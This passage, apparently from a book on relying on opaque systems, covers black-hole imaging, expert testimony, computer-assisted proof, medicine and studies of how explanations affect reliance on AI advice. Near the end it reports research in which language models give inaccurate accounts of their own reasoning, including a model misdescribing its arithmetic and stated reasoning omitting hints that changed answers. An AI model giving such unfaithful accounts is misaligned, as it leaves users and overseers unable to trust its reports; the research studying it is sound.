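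*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes how the telescope's scientists dealt with this by running several imaging methods that fill the gaps in different ways. They accepted the bright ring because it appeared across the methods. The positions of the bright spots on the ring varied with the method, so the scientists treated them as products of the processing.

The scientists did not use machine learning for their official images, but the paper argues that the same kind of check would justify relying on opaque machine-learning programs. Developers should train these programs on a wide range of possibilities and track any bias they introduce. Scientists should first try the programs on objects that other methods have already explored. Beyond those objects, they should accept a program's results only where independent methods agree.

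Volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails in photographs from the Hubble Space Telescope, and researchers used their work to train an opaque classifier that searched the whole archive. It reported 2,487 new trails, and the scientists confirmed 1,701 of them. They did not need to know how the program recognised a trail, because they could look at each one it reported. This check catches only false alarms. To learn how many trails the program had missed, someone would have to search pictures where it had reported none.

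Independent confirmation is harder to get for PRIMO, a program that produced a much sharper picture of the black hole in the galaxy M87. PRIMO fills gaps in the telescope's data with what it learned from 30,720 simulated images. Its designers set the mass of the simulated black holes partly from the telescope's earlier results, which came from the same observations. If PRIMO's picture agrees with the earlier one, the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, for much the same reason that Roxanne's was no evidence at all. PRIMO's case is better than hers, because researchers also trained the method on random blobs instead of simulated black holes, and it still reconstructed images well. The paper nevertheless advises against relying on details finer than the telescope can resolve, since no other method can check them.

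The simulations have caused more trouble than the learning programs. Researchers compared their simulations of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy with eleven observed facts, and none matched all eleven. Six seemed to match at first, but failed when the researchers ran them for longer. These independent checks show that something is wrong, but the researchers cannot tell whether the physics is incomplete, a measurement is incorrect or the computation is at fault.

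### What understanding adds to a record

Someone who understands a system can say which conditions its record depends on, which can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose 20 features of a case, such as the lighting or the make of camera, might affect a classifier, and each is either present or absent. They can combine in more than a million ways. To rule out a failure rate of 1 percent in every combination, a tester would need 299 uses without a failure in each, or more than 313 million in all. If she knows that only three of the features matter, there are eight combinations to test, and 2,392 uses are enough.

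A tester who doesn't understand the classifier can avoid testing every combination by picking cases at random from those the classifier will be used on. Each combination then appears in the tests about as often as it will in use, and 299 uses without a failure are enough to rule out an overall failure rate of 1 percent. But this works only while the mix of cases stays the same. When the mix changes, she has to test again, and she may not know that it has changed.

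A tester could also vary the conditions deliberately. The engineers who exposed Volkswagen measured the exhaust while driving on ordinary roads, and they did not need to read the software. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari was also a test from outside. But wide testing replaces understanding partly by producing some. A tester who finds that the tag matters has gained some understanding of the classifier, because she can now say how its answers would change if the pictures did.

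The difficulty is knowing what to vary. Lapuschkin and colleagues thought to vary the tag because they had used a method that marks the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer, and the marks clustered in a bottom corner. They missed the padding around the aeroplanes when they looked through marked pictures by eye, and found it only when a program sorted the pictures into groups. They argue that without understanding, people can only monitor behaviour and measure performance.

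Monitoring is enough for many purposes. It works best when errors are frequent, visible and minor, but people have the least need to foresee errors of that kind. If a classifier's accuracy falls from 95 to 77.5 percent, a supervisor who checks the next 40 cases can expect about nine errors instead of two, and will soon notice. If a flight computer's failure rate rises from one in a billion hours to one in a million, the fleet will fly about a million hours on average before the first failure, which may be a crash.

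Doctors could not wait for the pneumonia programs to make errors, nor could they run the most direct test, which was to send asthmatics home and see how many died. The most accurate program was a neural network, and nobody could tell by inspecting it what it had learned about asthma. The researchers could have found out by giving it two invented patients who differed only in whether they had asthma and comparing the predictions. They still decided against using the network on patients, because they worried that it might have learned other rules of the same kind that nobody had thought to look for. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a model whose rules people could read, they found that it also treated a history of chest pain as a sign of lower risk.

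## Depending on experts, and systems that no expert understands

Caruana and his colleagues could read the rules in their model, but a doctor who uses such a model will seldom read them herself. She takes the researchers' word for what they found. Husserl's mathematician was in the same position if he took a philosopher's word that his methods were sound.

### Good reasons at second hand

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, listed things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argued that they can still be reasonable:

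1. Someone who has investigated a question properly can have good reasons for her answer.
2. A person who has not investigated it can have good reasons to believe that she has such reasons.
3. If he does, he has good reasons to believe the answer himself.
4. Therefore, he can have good reasons to believe the answer without having her evidence.

Hardwig thought this held even for someone who could not carry out the investigation, judge its quality or follow the evidence. He had struggled unsuccessfully with first-year calculus and doubted that he could ever follow the evidence for relativity, but he believed the theory anyway. He concluded that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself.

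Hardwig's main defence of the third premise is that most beliefs in a complex society would otherwise be irrational. The more a society discovered, the less rational its members would become, since each could check a smaller share of what was known. This gives us a motive for accepting the premise but doesn't explain why it is true. A simpler defence is that people who investigate a question properly are right more often than people who guess, so an expert's opinion is evidence for what she believes. Hardwig denied that it is evidence, because learning that an expert has evidence adds nothing to the evidence she already had. But it can add a great deal to what a patient has, if he had no evidence before he asked her.

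Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig described a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors about charmed particles, which decay almost as soon as they form. The team spent about 50 person-years preparing the equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data. Five groups then searched more than two million pictures and found 47 of the events they wanted. One of the physicists told Hardwig that many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. None of the authors, all experimentalists, could have revised the theory if the results had required it, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

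According to Hardwig, we must accept either that a person can know something without having the evidence for it, perhaps without fully understanding it, or that only the team as a whole knows what the paper reports. The choice matters for a theory of knowledge, but an engineer who needs the team's measurement has the same grounds for using it either way.

### Whether choosing an expert already takes expertise

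The second premise faces an old objection. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether someone can distinguish a real doctor from an impostor. If a patient has to know medicine to tell the difference, he can't have good reasons for believing his doctor unless he is nearly a doctor himself. Hardwig conceded much of this. A patient can expose an obvious quack by asking the right questions, and he can ask other doctors about his own, but then he is relying on those other doctors.

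Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, complained that this leaves the patient's trust blind, and looked for evidence a novice can use. The novice can listen to how rival experts answer one another's arguments, count how many other experts agree with each, and check their credentials, who pays them and how often they have been right.

The number of experts who agree can be a misleading guide to whether they are right. Suppose a patient has no idea whether a lump is harmless, and he consults doctors who are each right 80 percent of the time. If one doctor calls it harmless, the chance that it is harmless is 80 percent. If three doctors independently say so, the chance rises to about 98 percent. But if the second and third only repeat what the first one said, the chance is still 80 percent. Goldman makes the same point with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes.

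Information about funding is often easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader can see why sponsorship matters here without knowing anything about cancer.

Goldman thought experts' track records might be the best evidence of whether to trust them. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will see whether she was right. Similarly, a driver who can't repair an engine can tell whether it runs after the mechanic has finished. Once a few experts have proved themselves this way, people also have some reason to believe those experts' students.

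This is a good answer to the objection, because recognising success often takes much less knowledge than achieving it. The answer is weaker in fields where outsiders can't recognise success. Weber's audience could see whether prices had risen, but not which of the economists' competing explanations was correct.

### What it means for nobody to understand

Hardwig held that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. But that person can get the evidence by testing a thing, without understanding why it works. The first surgeons to use ether, for example, had evidence because they had seen it work.

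The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard definitions of opacity in 2009. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know every element of it that bears on whether she should believe the result. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. A calculator's routine is opaque to the pupil who uses it but not to its programmer. A simulation with a trillion steps is essentially opaque to every human, because checking one step a second without sleep would take about 32,000 years.

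In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge describes fundamental opacity, a third level that he and Paul Grünke added, where no one can know every relevant element. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) makes the idea more practical by asking whether the person responsible for a decision can survey the steps in time to make it.

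These definitions depend heavily on what counts as "relevant". If every step is relevant, any long calculation is essentially opaque, including many that nobody worries about. If the only relevant steps are those that could make the answer wrong in the case at hand, a scientist may know enough about a simulation without following most of it. Calling a system opaque therefore doesn't settle whether people may rely on it.

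Deep opacity also occurs outside AI. Boge argues that even the manufacturers of scientific instruments understand their products only to a certain degree, and rely partly on rules of thumb and practical experience. Combining parts from several manufacturers adds uncertainty, even with only a few parts.

### A proof too long to check by hand

Appel and Haken trace the four-colour problem to 1852, when Francis Guthrie asked his brother whether four colours are enough for every map if countries that share a border must have different colours. Appel and Haken proved in 1976 that four are enough, but they needed a computer.

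We can follow the idea of the proof without a computer. Consider a map in which exactly three borders meet at every corner. Let N be the number of corners, E the number of borders and F the number of countries, counting the surrounding area as one. Euler's formula says that

N − E + F = 2

Every border has two ends and three borders meet at each corner, so 3N = 2E. Every border also belongs to two countries, so the average number of borders per country is

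2E/F = 6 − 12/F

This average is always less than 6, so every such map has at least one country with five borders or fewer. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would be the smallest. If that map had a country with three neighbours, we could merge the country into one of them, colour the smaller map with four colours and then restore the country. Its neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving one for it, so the map would not need five.

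Gonthier explains in *Formal Proof* that Alfred Kempe thought in 1879 that he had also dealt with countries with four and five neighbours. His argument for five was wrong, but nobody noticed for ten years. Appel and Haken replaced that case with more than a thousand larger groups of countries. They showed that every map must contain one of these groups, and that none can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. In a simpler version of the proof from 1995, 137 of the 633 groups required about 20 million cases each.

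In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko claimed that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem had brought experiment into mathematics. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his argument. Mathematicians had expected a proof to be convincing, formalizable and surveyable, but nobody could check the computer's calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians accepted them because they believed on empirical grounds that the computer was reliable, just as a chemist believes a balance is reliable. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem was the first that people knew partly by experience, and that mathematics was now open to the kinds of error found in experimental science.

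Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it, and that a proof someone can't follow is not a new kind of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that calculation has always been partly empirical, whether a person or a machine does it. Secco and Pereira report Appel's recollection that an early audience split by age. People over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, and people under forty could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculation was.

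Secco and Pereira also point out that Tymoczko used "survey" to mean both grasping how a proof works as a whole and checking it step by step. Mathematicians can grasp the proof of the four-colour theorem as a whole. They understand why it is enough to check those groups of countries, and they leave the checking to the computer.

### Burge's reply and the checking of the checker

The philosopher Tyler Burge argued that people may accept what others tell them unless they have reason not to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* notes that he later extended this work to computer-aided proof. In 1998 he compared the computer to memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a minor result last week can use it to prove a new theorem without first testing her memory. Her reason for believing the theorem is the reasoning she remembers, not a statistic about how often she remembers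 correctly. Burge argued that a program can similarly do a mathematician's reasoning for her. Her belief still rests on reason rather than on an experiment, although she should give it up if she learns that the computer was faulty.

Burge's reply is persuasive when programmers know what the program is doing at each stage and why, as Appel and Haken did. It would not apply to a neural network that had learned from examples to recognise harmless groups of countries. If such a network approved every group, mathematicians would have the kind of evidence a good track record provides, but they would not be relying on anyone's reasoning. Burge's reply also concerns the kind of justification people have, and he doesn't claim that computers seldom make mistakes.

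Tymoczko's worry about error led to more practical work. Gonthier observes that rerunning a program on the same input is weak evidence that it is correct, because every run repeats the programmer's mistakes. In 2000, he and his colleagues began to write a formal proof that part of the 1995 program did what it should. To settle whether they had correctly stated what it should do, they then formalized the whole theorem, finishing in 2005. A separate program, the proof assistant Coq, checked every logical step.

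People still have to trust Coq and the computer it runs on, and they have to read the formal statement to check that it matches the theorem they mean. But Coq has checked many other proofs, so people have had many chances to notice a fault in it, whereas few had a reason to run the original colouring program. Formal checking therefore reduced what mathematicians had to take on trust.

Making every step explicit forced the team to see why the proof worked, and this led to new mathematics, which pleasantly surprised Gonthier. Mathematicians no longer doubt the theorem and have ample grounds for relying on it, but they have kept looking for other proofs because they also want an explanation. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (September 2026) reported one that had given them new insights into graphs, the networks of points and lines that represent such maps.

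### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

In medicine, people have often gone much longer without an explanation. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. Doctors prescribed it for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and swelling. Biochemists now know which enzymes aspirin disables and how it attaches to them.

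They know less about lithium. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that it calmed patients with mania, and it remains a standard treatment for bipolar disorder. It affects several enzymes in the brain, but researchers do not agree on which of these effects steadies a patient's mood.

William Morton gave a famous public demonstration of ether as an anaesthetic in Boston in 1846. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently found that the better an anaesthetic dissolves in oil, the less of it a patient needs. Their rule predicted doses quite well, but some chemicals that dissolve well in oil don't put anyone to sleep. Many anaesthetics strengthen the effect of GABA, a substance that quietens nerve cells, while ketamine mainly blocks a different signal. Researchers still dispute how these changes produce unconsciousness.

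In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the ethicist Alex John London (2019) used aspirin and lithium to argue against demanding explanations from diagnostic systems. Medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete, and plausible theories have led doctors to use harmful treatments. London therefore thinks medicine is right to put careful tests of whether a treatment works before an account of how it works. He would likewise judge an opaque system by whether someone has shown that it is accurate for a particular use.

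A trial of heart drugs supports his view of theories. In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack, because the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats and patients with extra heartbeats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared the drugs with a placebo. After about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking the placebo.

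This shows that a trial should overrule a theory when the two conflict, but knowledge of mechanisms is still useful. Doctors can't say how lithium steadies mood, but they know that the kidneys handle it much like sodium. A patient who cuts down on salt retains more lithium, so her usual dose may poison her. In the late 1940s, several Americans on low-salt diets died after seasoning their food with lithium chloride. As with Kieras's control panel, the most useful knowledge was about what would change the result, and people could have it without the deeper theory.

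### Whether a model is like a drug

An aspirin tablet sold today contains the same active molecule as one sold in 1899. A company that altered the molecule would have to run new trials, whereas a software company may replace a model overnight. A hospital can remove this difference by insisting on a fixed version of the model. A fixed model is more uniform than any drug, since every copy contains exactly the same numbers.

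Moving a diagnostic model to a new hospital causes more trouble than moving a drug. Human bodies vary, but the basic chemistry a drug acts on is much the same in Oslo and Lagos. A diagnostic model works on records and images, which also reflect the habits and equipment of the hospital that produced them. The pneumonia programs' error about asthma came from such habits.

Drug trials also count how many patients recover or die with and without the drug, while many studies of diagnostic models only count how often the model labels stored records correctly. Counting correct labels is closer to counting extra heartbeats than to counting deaths, because a correct label may come too late to help the patient or may lead to treatment she didn't need.

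London's argument is therefore convincing for a fixed model tested for a stated purpose, on patients like those it will be used on, measuring outcomes that matter to them. He himself asks for tests tied to particular uses. The argument gives less support to relying on a general-purpose chatbot, because people may ask it about anything from contracts to chemotherapy, and no trial could cover every question.

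### How much developers can see

Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Nobody writes the rules these models follow, so developers have to study a finished model much as biologists study an organism.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, produced some of its answers. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another computed that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, an account as unreliable as that of the readers who thought they recognised whole words at a glance.

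The researchers also tested their explanations by intervening on the model. The model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered Sacramento. They could therefore say how changing a part would change the answer, so they understood at least that one answer in the ordinary sense of the word.

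The researchers acknowledged that they had traced a simplified copy of the model, which may not always work as the original does. Their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing. A prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human work to analyse.

Models have since become far more capable. In June 2026, Schliesser wrote that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind a model's output as it is produced, and that it is not obvious that they always could afterwards. He is especially worried about finding the cause of a failure. After a plane crash, investigators can use the flight recorders and may reassemble the wreck to find out what went wrong. With a language model, they may be able to tell which output contributed to an accident, but not which instructions or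 internal states caused that output. Engineers found what had destroyed Ariane 5, so they knew what to fix. A developer who can't find the cause may only be able to retrain the model and test it again.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran commented that relying on these models is much like relying on human experts, who are opaque too, and Schliesser agreed. Another reader objected that an auditor can at least ask officials afterwards why they did something. The officials' answers may be wrong, but the auditor can check them against documents and their colleagues' accounts.

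### Protein shapes without an account of folding

Opacity might also prevent scientists from understanding the world through a model, even if they can rely on its predictions. Sullivan holds that the main obstacle is uncertainty about how the model is connected to what it models. Boge thinks this account is incomplete, and uses AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example.

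A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which often determines what it does. For fifty years, nobody could accurately predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids. AlphaFold2 did so in 2020, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Scientists had established about 300,000 shapes by experiment, and AI has now predicted more than 200 million. But Boge points out that scientists still want to know why a protein folds as it does.

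Boge argues that networks like this are opaque in a way that ordinary simulations are not, because people may not know what the network has learned. He describes a network that sorted records of particle collisions into known and new kinds. Physicists do this partly by calculating the masses of particles that appear briefly during the collision. When researchers removed the mass information from the data, the network failed, so it had evidently learned to use mass too. The test worked because the researchers already knew which quantity to remove. It would not reveal a quantity that a network had discovered but no physicist had thought of.

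Researchers have compared many of AlphaFold2's predictions with shapes found by experiment, so its connection to real proteins is well established, but they still lack an explanation of folding. Boge could blame the model's opacity for this. Sullivan could answer that AlphaFold2 predicts the finished shape and was never meant to describe how the chain gets there. A printed list of 200 million shapes would be transparent and would explain folding no better, so the missing explanation is not good evidence that opacity is to blame.

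Boge's point about learning still holds despite this answer. AlphaFold2 may contain regularities that would help scientists explain protein folding, but its opacity prevents scientists from reading them. Sullivan is right about a different kind of understanding. A biologist can use a predicted shape to see why a mutation stops an enzyme from working, just as a driver can learn how much petrol she has from a gauge she has never opened. The biologist can also have the shape checked by experiment before she spends years developing a drug that fits it.

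### Who can betray us

A drug that fails can disappoint a patient but not betray him. Annette Baier made the same point about an alarm clock. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), she argued that trusting someone means accepting that she could harm you and counting on her good will to stop her. People can also rely on a person without trusting him in this sense. Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had overslept, Baier wrote, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed their trust.

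On her account, a patient can trust his doctor and perhaps the company that made the doctor's diagnostic model, but he can only rely on the model itself. The distinction matters in practice because we have different reasons for doubting people and things. The company that tests a model, for example, may want to please its sponsor, a motive the model lacks. Hardwig noted that scientists are horrified when a colleague turns out to have faked results. Besides showing that one source was inaccurate, the fraud reminds them how much of their own work rests on results they never checked.

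C. Thi Nguyen disagrees with Baier about whether people can trust things. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), he argues that to trust something is to stop asking whether it will do its part. A climber who trusts her rope stops wondering whether it will hold and concentrates on the rock. People can trust ropes, search engines and their own memories in this way, and may feel betrayed when one of them fails, although none of them has good will. Nguyen thinks people need this attitude because nobody can keep every question open, which is also why Whitehead wanted people to calculate without thinking.

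Both kinds of attitude exist, and it matters little which one we call trust. Baier's account better explains why a faked trial is worse than an inaccurate one, while Nguyen's better explains what people risk when they stop thinking about a device. A climber can reasonably stop questioning her rope halfway up a cliff if she inspected it that morning and knows that a sharp edge could cut it. Someone who has asked a chatbot a hundred easy questions may stop questioning it just as completely, without having inspected it or learned what would make it fail.

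## Whether explanations help people rely on systems correctly

Having a chatbot explain its answers might help people who do not know what would make it fail. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people accept a system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In most experiments, people who saw explanations accepted more advice but became little or no better at spotting bad advice.

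### Accepting and rejecting advice

When a system advises someone on a yes-or-no question, her decision can turn out in four ways:

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts it | Correct decision | Wrong decision (over-reliance) |
| She rejects it | Wrong decision (under-reliance) | Correct decision |

She relies on the system correctly when she accepts its right advice and rejects its wrong advice. Suppose a loan officer decides 100 applications with a system that is right about 80 of them, and the bank then adds explanations to its advice:

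| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 60 | 64 |
| Rejects right advice | 20 | 16 |
| Accepts wrong advice | 8 | 12 |
| Rejects wrong advice | 12 | 8 |
| Correct decisions | 72 | 72 |

She now accepts the advice 76 times instead of 68. Of the eight extra times, the advice is right in four and wrong in four, so she still makes 72 correct decisions. She would have made 80 correct decisions by always accepting the advice.

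Accuracy can also improve without any improvement in judgement. Suppose the advice is right with probability p, and explanations raise acceptance by d percentage points for right and wrong advice alike. Accuracy then changes by

pd − (1 − p)d = (2p − 1)d

If a system is right 75 percent of the time and people accept 10 points more of its advice, their accuracy rises by 5 points. An on-screen instruction to trust the system could have the same effect. Researchers therefore have to count acceptances of right and wrong advice separately to find out whether explanations help people judge advice.

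### Explanations written by language models

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, ran an experiment with 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each person saw 16 advertisements and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. A language model gave everyone a verdict on each car, and half of the participants also saw a short explanation. Three car experts decided the correct answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that the model's verdict was correct for exactly 75 percent of them.

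With explanations, people made about 3 percentage points more correct decisions, just enough to pass the statistical test the researchers had set in advance. They accepted 74.6 percent of the right advice, compared with 69.9 percent without explanations. But they rejected only 37.7 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 40.0 percent without explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations made people more willing to agree with a model that was usually right, but not noticeably better at catching its mistakes. Even the most accurate group, which made the correct decision 66.9 percent of the time, would have done better by always agreeing with the model.

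The researchers also showed some participants two further verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the car's specifications. When these agreed, people were more likely to accept the overall verdict, though the researchers had made sure the model was no more accurate in those cases. Agreement is usually a good sign, but these verdicts all came from the same language model, so they were not independent opinions.

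*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 320 people on 20 cases each. Some predicted whether a student had passed a course, and others whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a language model's prediction. One group got no explanation, and the others read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive one.

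The four groups were about equally accurate. People who read neutral explanations followed the model significantly more often than those who saw only its predictions. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers found that much of this increase came from cases where the model was wrong. The model was GPT-4o, which was out of date by the time they finished. They compared its explanations with those of newer models and did not expect very different results, but they did not test the newer explanations on people.

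Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept a system's advice whether or not it was right. The system they tested was about as accurate as the people using it. People using the system did better than either people or the system alone, but explanations did not add to this improvement. The researchers observed that explanations had improved results in earlier studies only where the system alone did better than both people alone and people using the system. There, anything that persuades people to agree with the system more often is likely to improve their results.

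A small calculation shows why a convincing explanation may be poor evidence. Let p again be the chance that the advice is right. Let s be the chance that the system gives a convincing explanation when it is right, and u the chance that it gives one when it is wrong. After reading a convincing explanation, the chance that the advice is right is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)u)

If a system is right 80 percent of the time and its explanations are convincing 90 percent of the time whether it is right or wrong, a convincing explanation leaves the probability that its answer is right at 80 percent, so the reader has learned nothing about this case. If its explanations are still convincing 90 percent of the time when it is right but only 30 percent of the time when it is wrong, that probability rises to about 92 percent. A system that can argue equally well for any answer therefore makes people feel more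 confident without giving them good reason to be.

### Seeing exactly how a model works

These explanations were only a language model's account of its verdict. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people do better when they can see the actual calculation. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model.

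The model multiplied each feature, such as floor area or number of bathrooms, by a fixed weight and added up the results. Some people saw these weights, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used two features for some people and eight for others. The predictions were always the same, so any difference in people's estimates had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

People who could see how the two-feature model calculated its prices were best at predicting the price it would give a new apartment. They therefore understood it better by the usual test, which is whether someone can foresee how a result would change. But they did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. The last two apartments were unusual because they had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too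 high. People who could see the calculation corrected these mistakes less than people who could not.

The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they gave some participants a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the difference almost disappeared. In the third experiment, people estimated each price before seeing the model's prediction, and those who could see the calculation corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments.

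These participants had no training in property or statistics, and an experienced valuer might have noticed the extra bathrooms, but she would have been drawing on her knowledge of apartments. The visible calculation showed how the model would treat an extra bathroom, but not that buyers would pay less for it than the model's estimate implied.

### What the averages show

Single experiments can mislead, so researchers also pool many of them. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined 33 studies in which people had to choose the right category for each case. People who received both advice and explanations did better than people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual results vary. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with help did better than about 70 percent of those without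 it.

Most of that benefit came from the advice. Haag compared advice with and without explanations in studies with 7,706 participants and found that explanations gave an advantage of only 0.09 standard deviations. The average person with explanations did better than about 54 percent of those without them, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The advantage was 0.05 in the studies with the soundest methods, which could have been due to chance, and 0.28 in those with the weakest. No type of explanation was clearly better than the others, whether it listed the most important features, gave similar examples or described what would have changed the output.

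People with AI help often do better than people alone, but on average they do worse than whichever of the two is better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, put this loss at 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the system at the task, but worse than the system alone when the system was better. This may be because people who are good at a task are also better at telling when the system's advice is wrong.

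The same three researchers repeated the analysis for newer, generative systems in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and read 420 papers. People with AI help again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. The two analyses' estimates of this loss are too imprecise to show that it has grown, but it evidently persists with more capable systems.

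In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people gained more from AI help in experiments where the system gave explanations. This seems to contradict Haag's result, but Vaccaro's team compared different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had easier tasks or better systems. They warn that this part of their analysis cannot show what caused the difference. Haag's estimate is the better guide to what an explanation adds to advice because Haag compared people who received the same kind of help with and without explanations.

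### When an explanation makes checking easier

Explanations can help a good deal in some cases even when the average effect is this small. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) asked 4,302 people without medical training to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a study in which explanations improved clinicians' overall performance, defined as agreeing with right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. The review also lists the same study among three that found signs of over-reliance or related biases, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

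The difference between tasks probably arises partly because people can use some explanations, but not others, to check the advice. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's ability to verify a claim themselves better predicted how they relied on it. For example, suppose a system's answer is that 8,633 is not a prime number, meaning that it is the product of smaller whole numbers. Without an explanation, a pupil might have to try dividing it by each of the 24 primes up to 89. If the explanation is that 89 × 97 = 8,633, she can check the answer with one multiplication.

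Now suppose the system's answer is that 8,641 is prime, because no smaller number except 1 divides it. This explanation is true and easy to understand, but to check it she still has to do all 24 divisions, which is as much work as finding the answer herself.

The saving matters because people will not check everything. If the advice is wrong with probability e, and catching an error saves L minutes of trouble, checking is worth the time only when it takes less than

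eL

minutes, assuming the check always reveals an error. If one answer in ten is wrong and an error costs an hour, the pupil should spend up to 6 minutes checking. At half a minute per calculation, the multiplication is well worth doing, but the 24 divisions take 12 minutes. Without the factors, it makes sense for her to accept the answer unchecked, even though she knows it may be wrong.

The used-car buyers were more like the pupil with 8,641. The researchers had instructed the model to give reasons for its verdict, but a buyer who reads that the price is fair given the mileage may have no quick way to find out what similar cars sell for. A list of recent sales would have helped more. Mishra and colleagues also mention research in which people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies, which a reader can sometimes notice without redoing the task.

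Presentation alone seems to matter less. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* describes a small experiment on medical diagnosis in which people saw explanations as highlighted text, tables, flowcharts or decision trees. The format affected how much they trusted the system and how hard they found the task, but made no detectable difference to the accuracy of their diagnoses.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

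An explanation that people can follow may still misdescribe how the system reached its output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls an explanation plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the output, and useful if it helps people achieve their aims, such as making more accurate decisions.

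One image classifier used snow to recognise wolves. If a program explained the classifier's answers by citing the animal's pointed ears and grey coat, its explanations would be plausible but unfaithful. An explanation that cited the snow would be faithful. Many people would find it a strange reason for calling an animal a wolf, but it would be far more useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on the classifier in summer.

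People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, because they have to compare it with what the system does. For example, if an explanation highlights certain words as the reason for an answer, a researcher can delete or replace those words and see whether the answer changes. If it stays the same, the words may have mattered less than the explanation suggested. As Sun points out, explanations are always simplified, so faithfulness is a matter of degree.

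Language models make the problem harder because they can produce explanations of their answers in ordinary prose, and these may be no better than plausible guesses. Researchers who traced a model's internal workings found that it added numbers by one method while its explanation described another. Many models now also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which looks like a record of how the model reached its answer but may not be one.

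### What a model's stated reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test a model's stated reasoning without looking inside the model. They ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint added. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint was that a Stanford professor thinks a certain answer is correct. That answer was picked at random from those the model had not chosen. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

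*Lie to Me* (2026), which applies this kind of test to 12 models, defines the faithfulness rate as

answers that the hint influenced and whose reasoning acknowledges it / all answers that the hint influenced

If a hint changes 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 50 of them, the acknowledgment rate is 25 percent. The count of influenced answers is imperfect, because a model may change its answer by chance when asked the same question twice.

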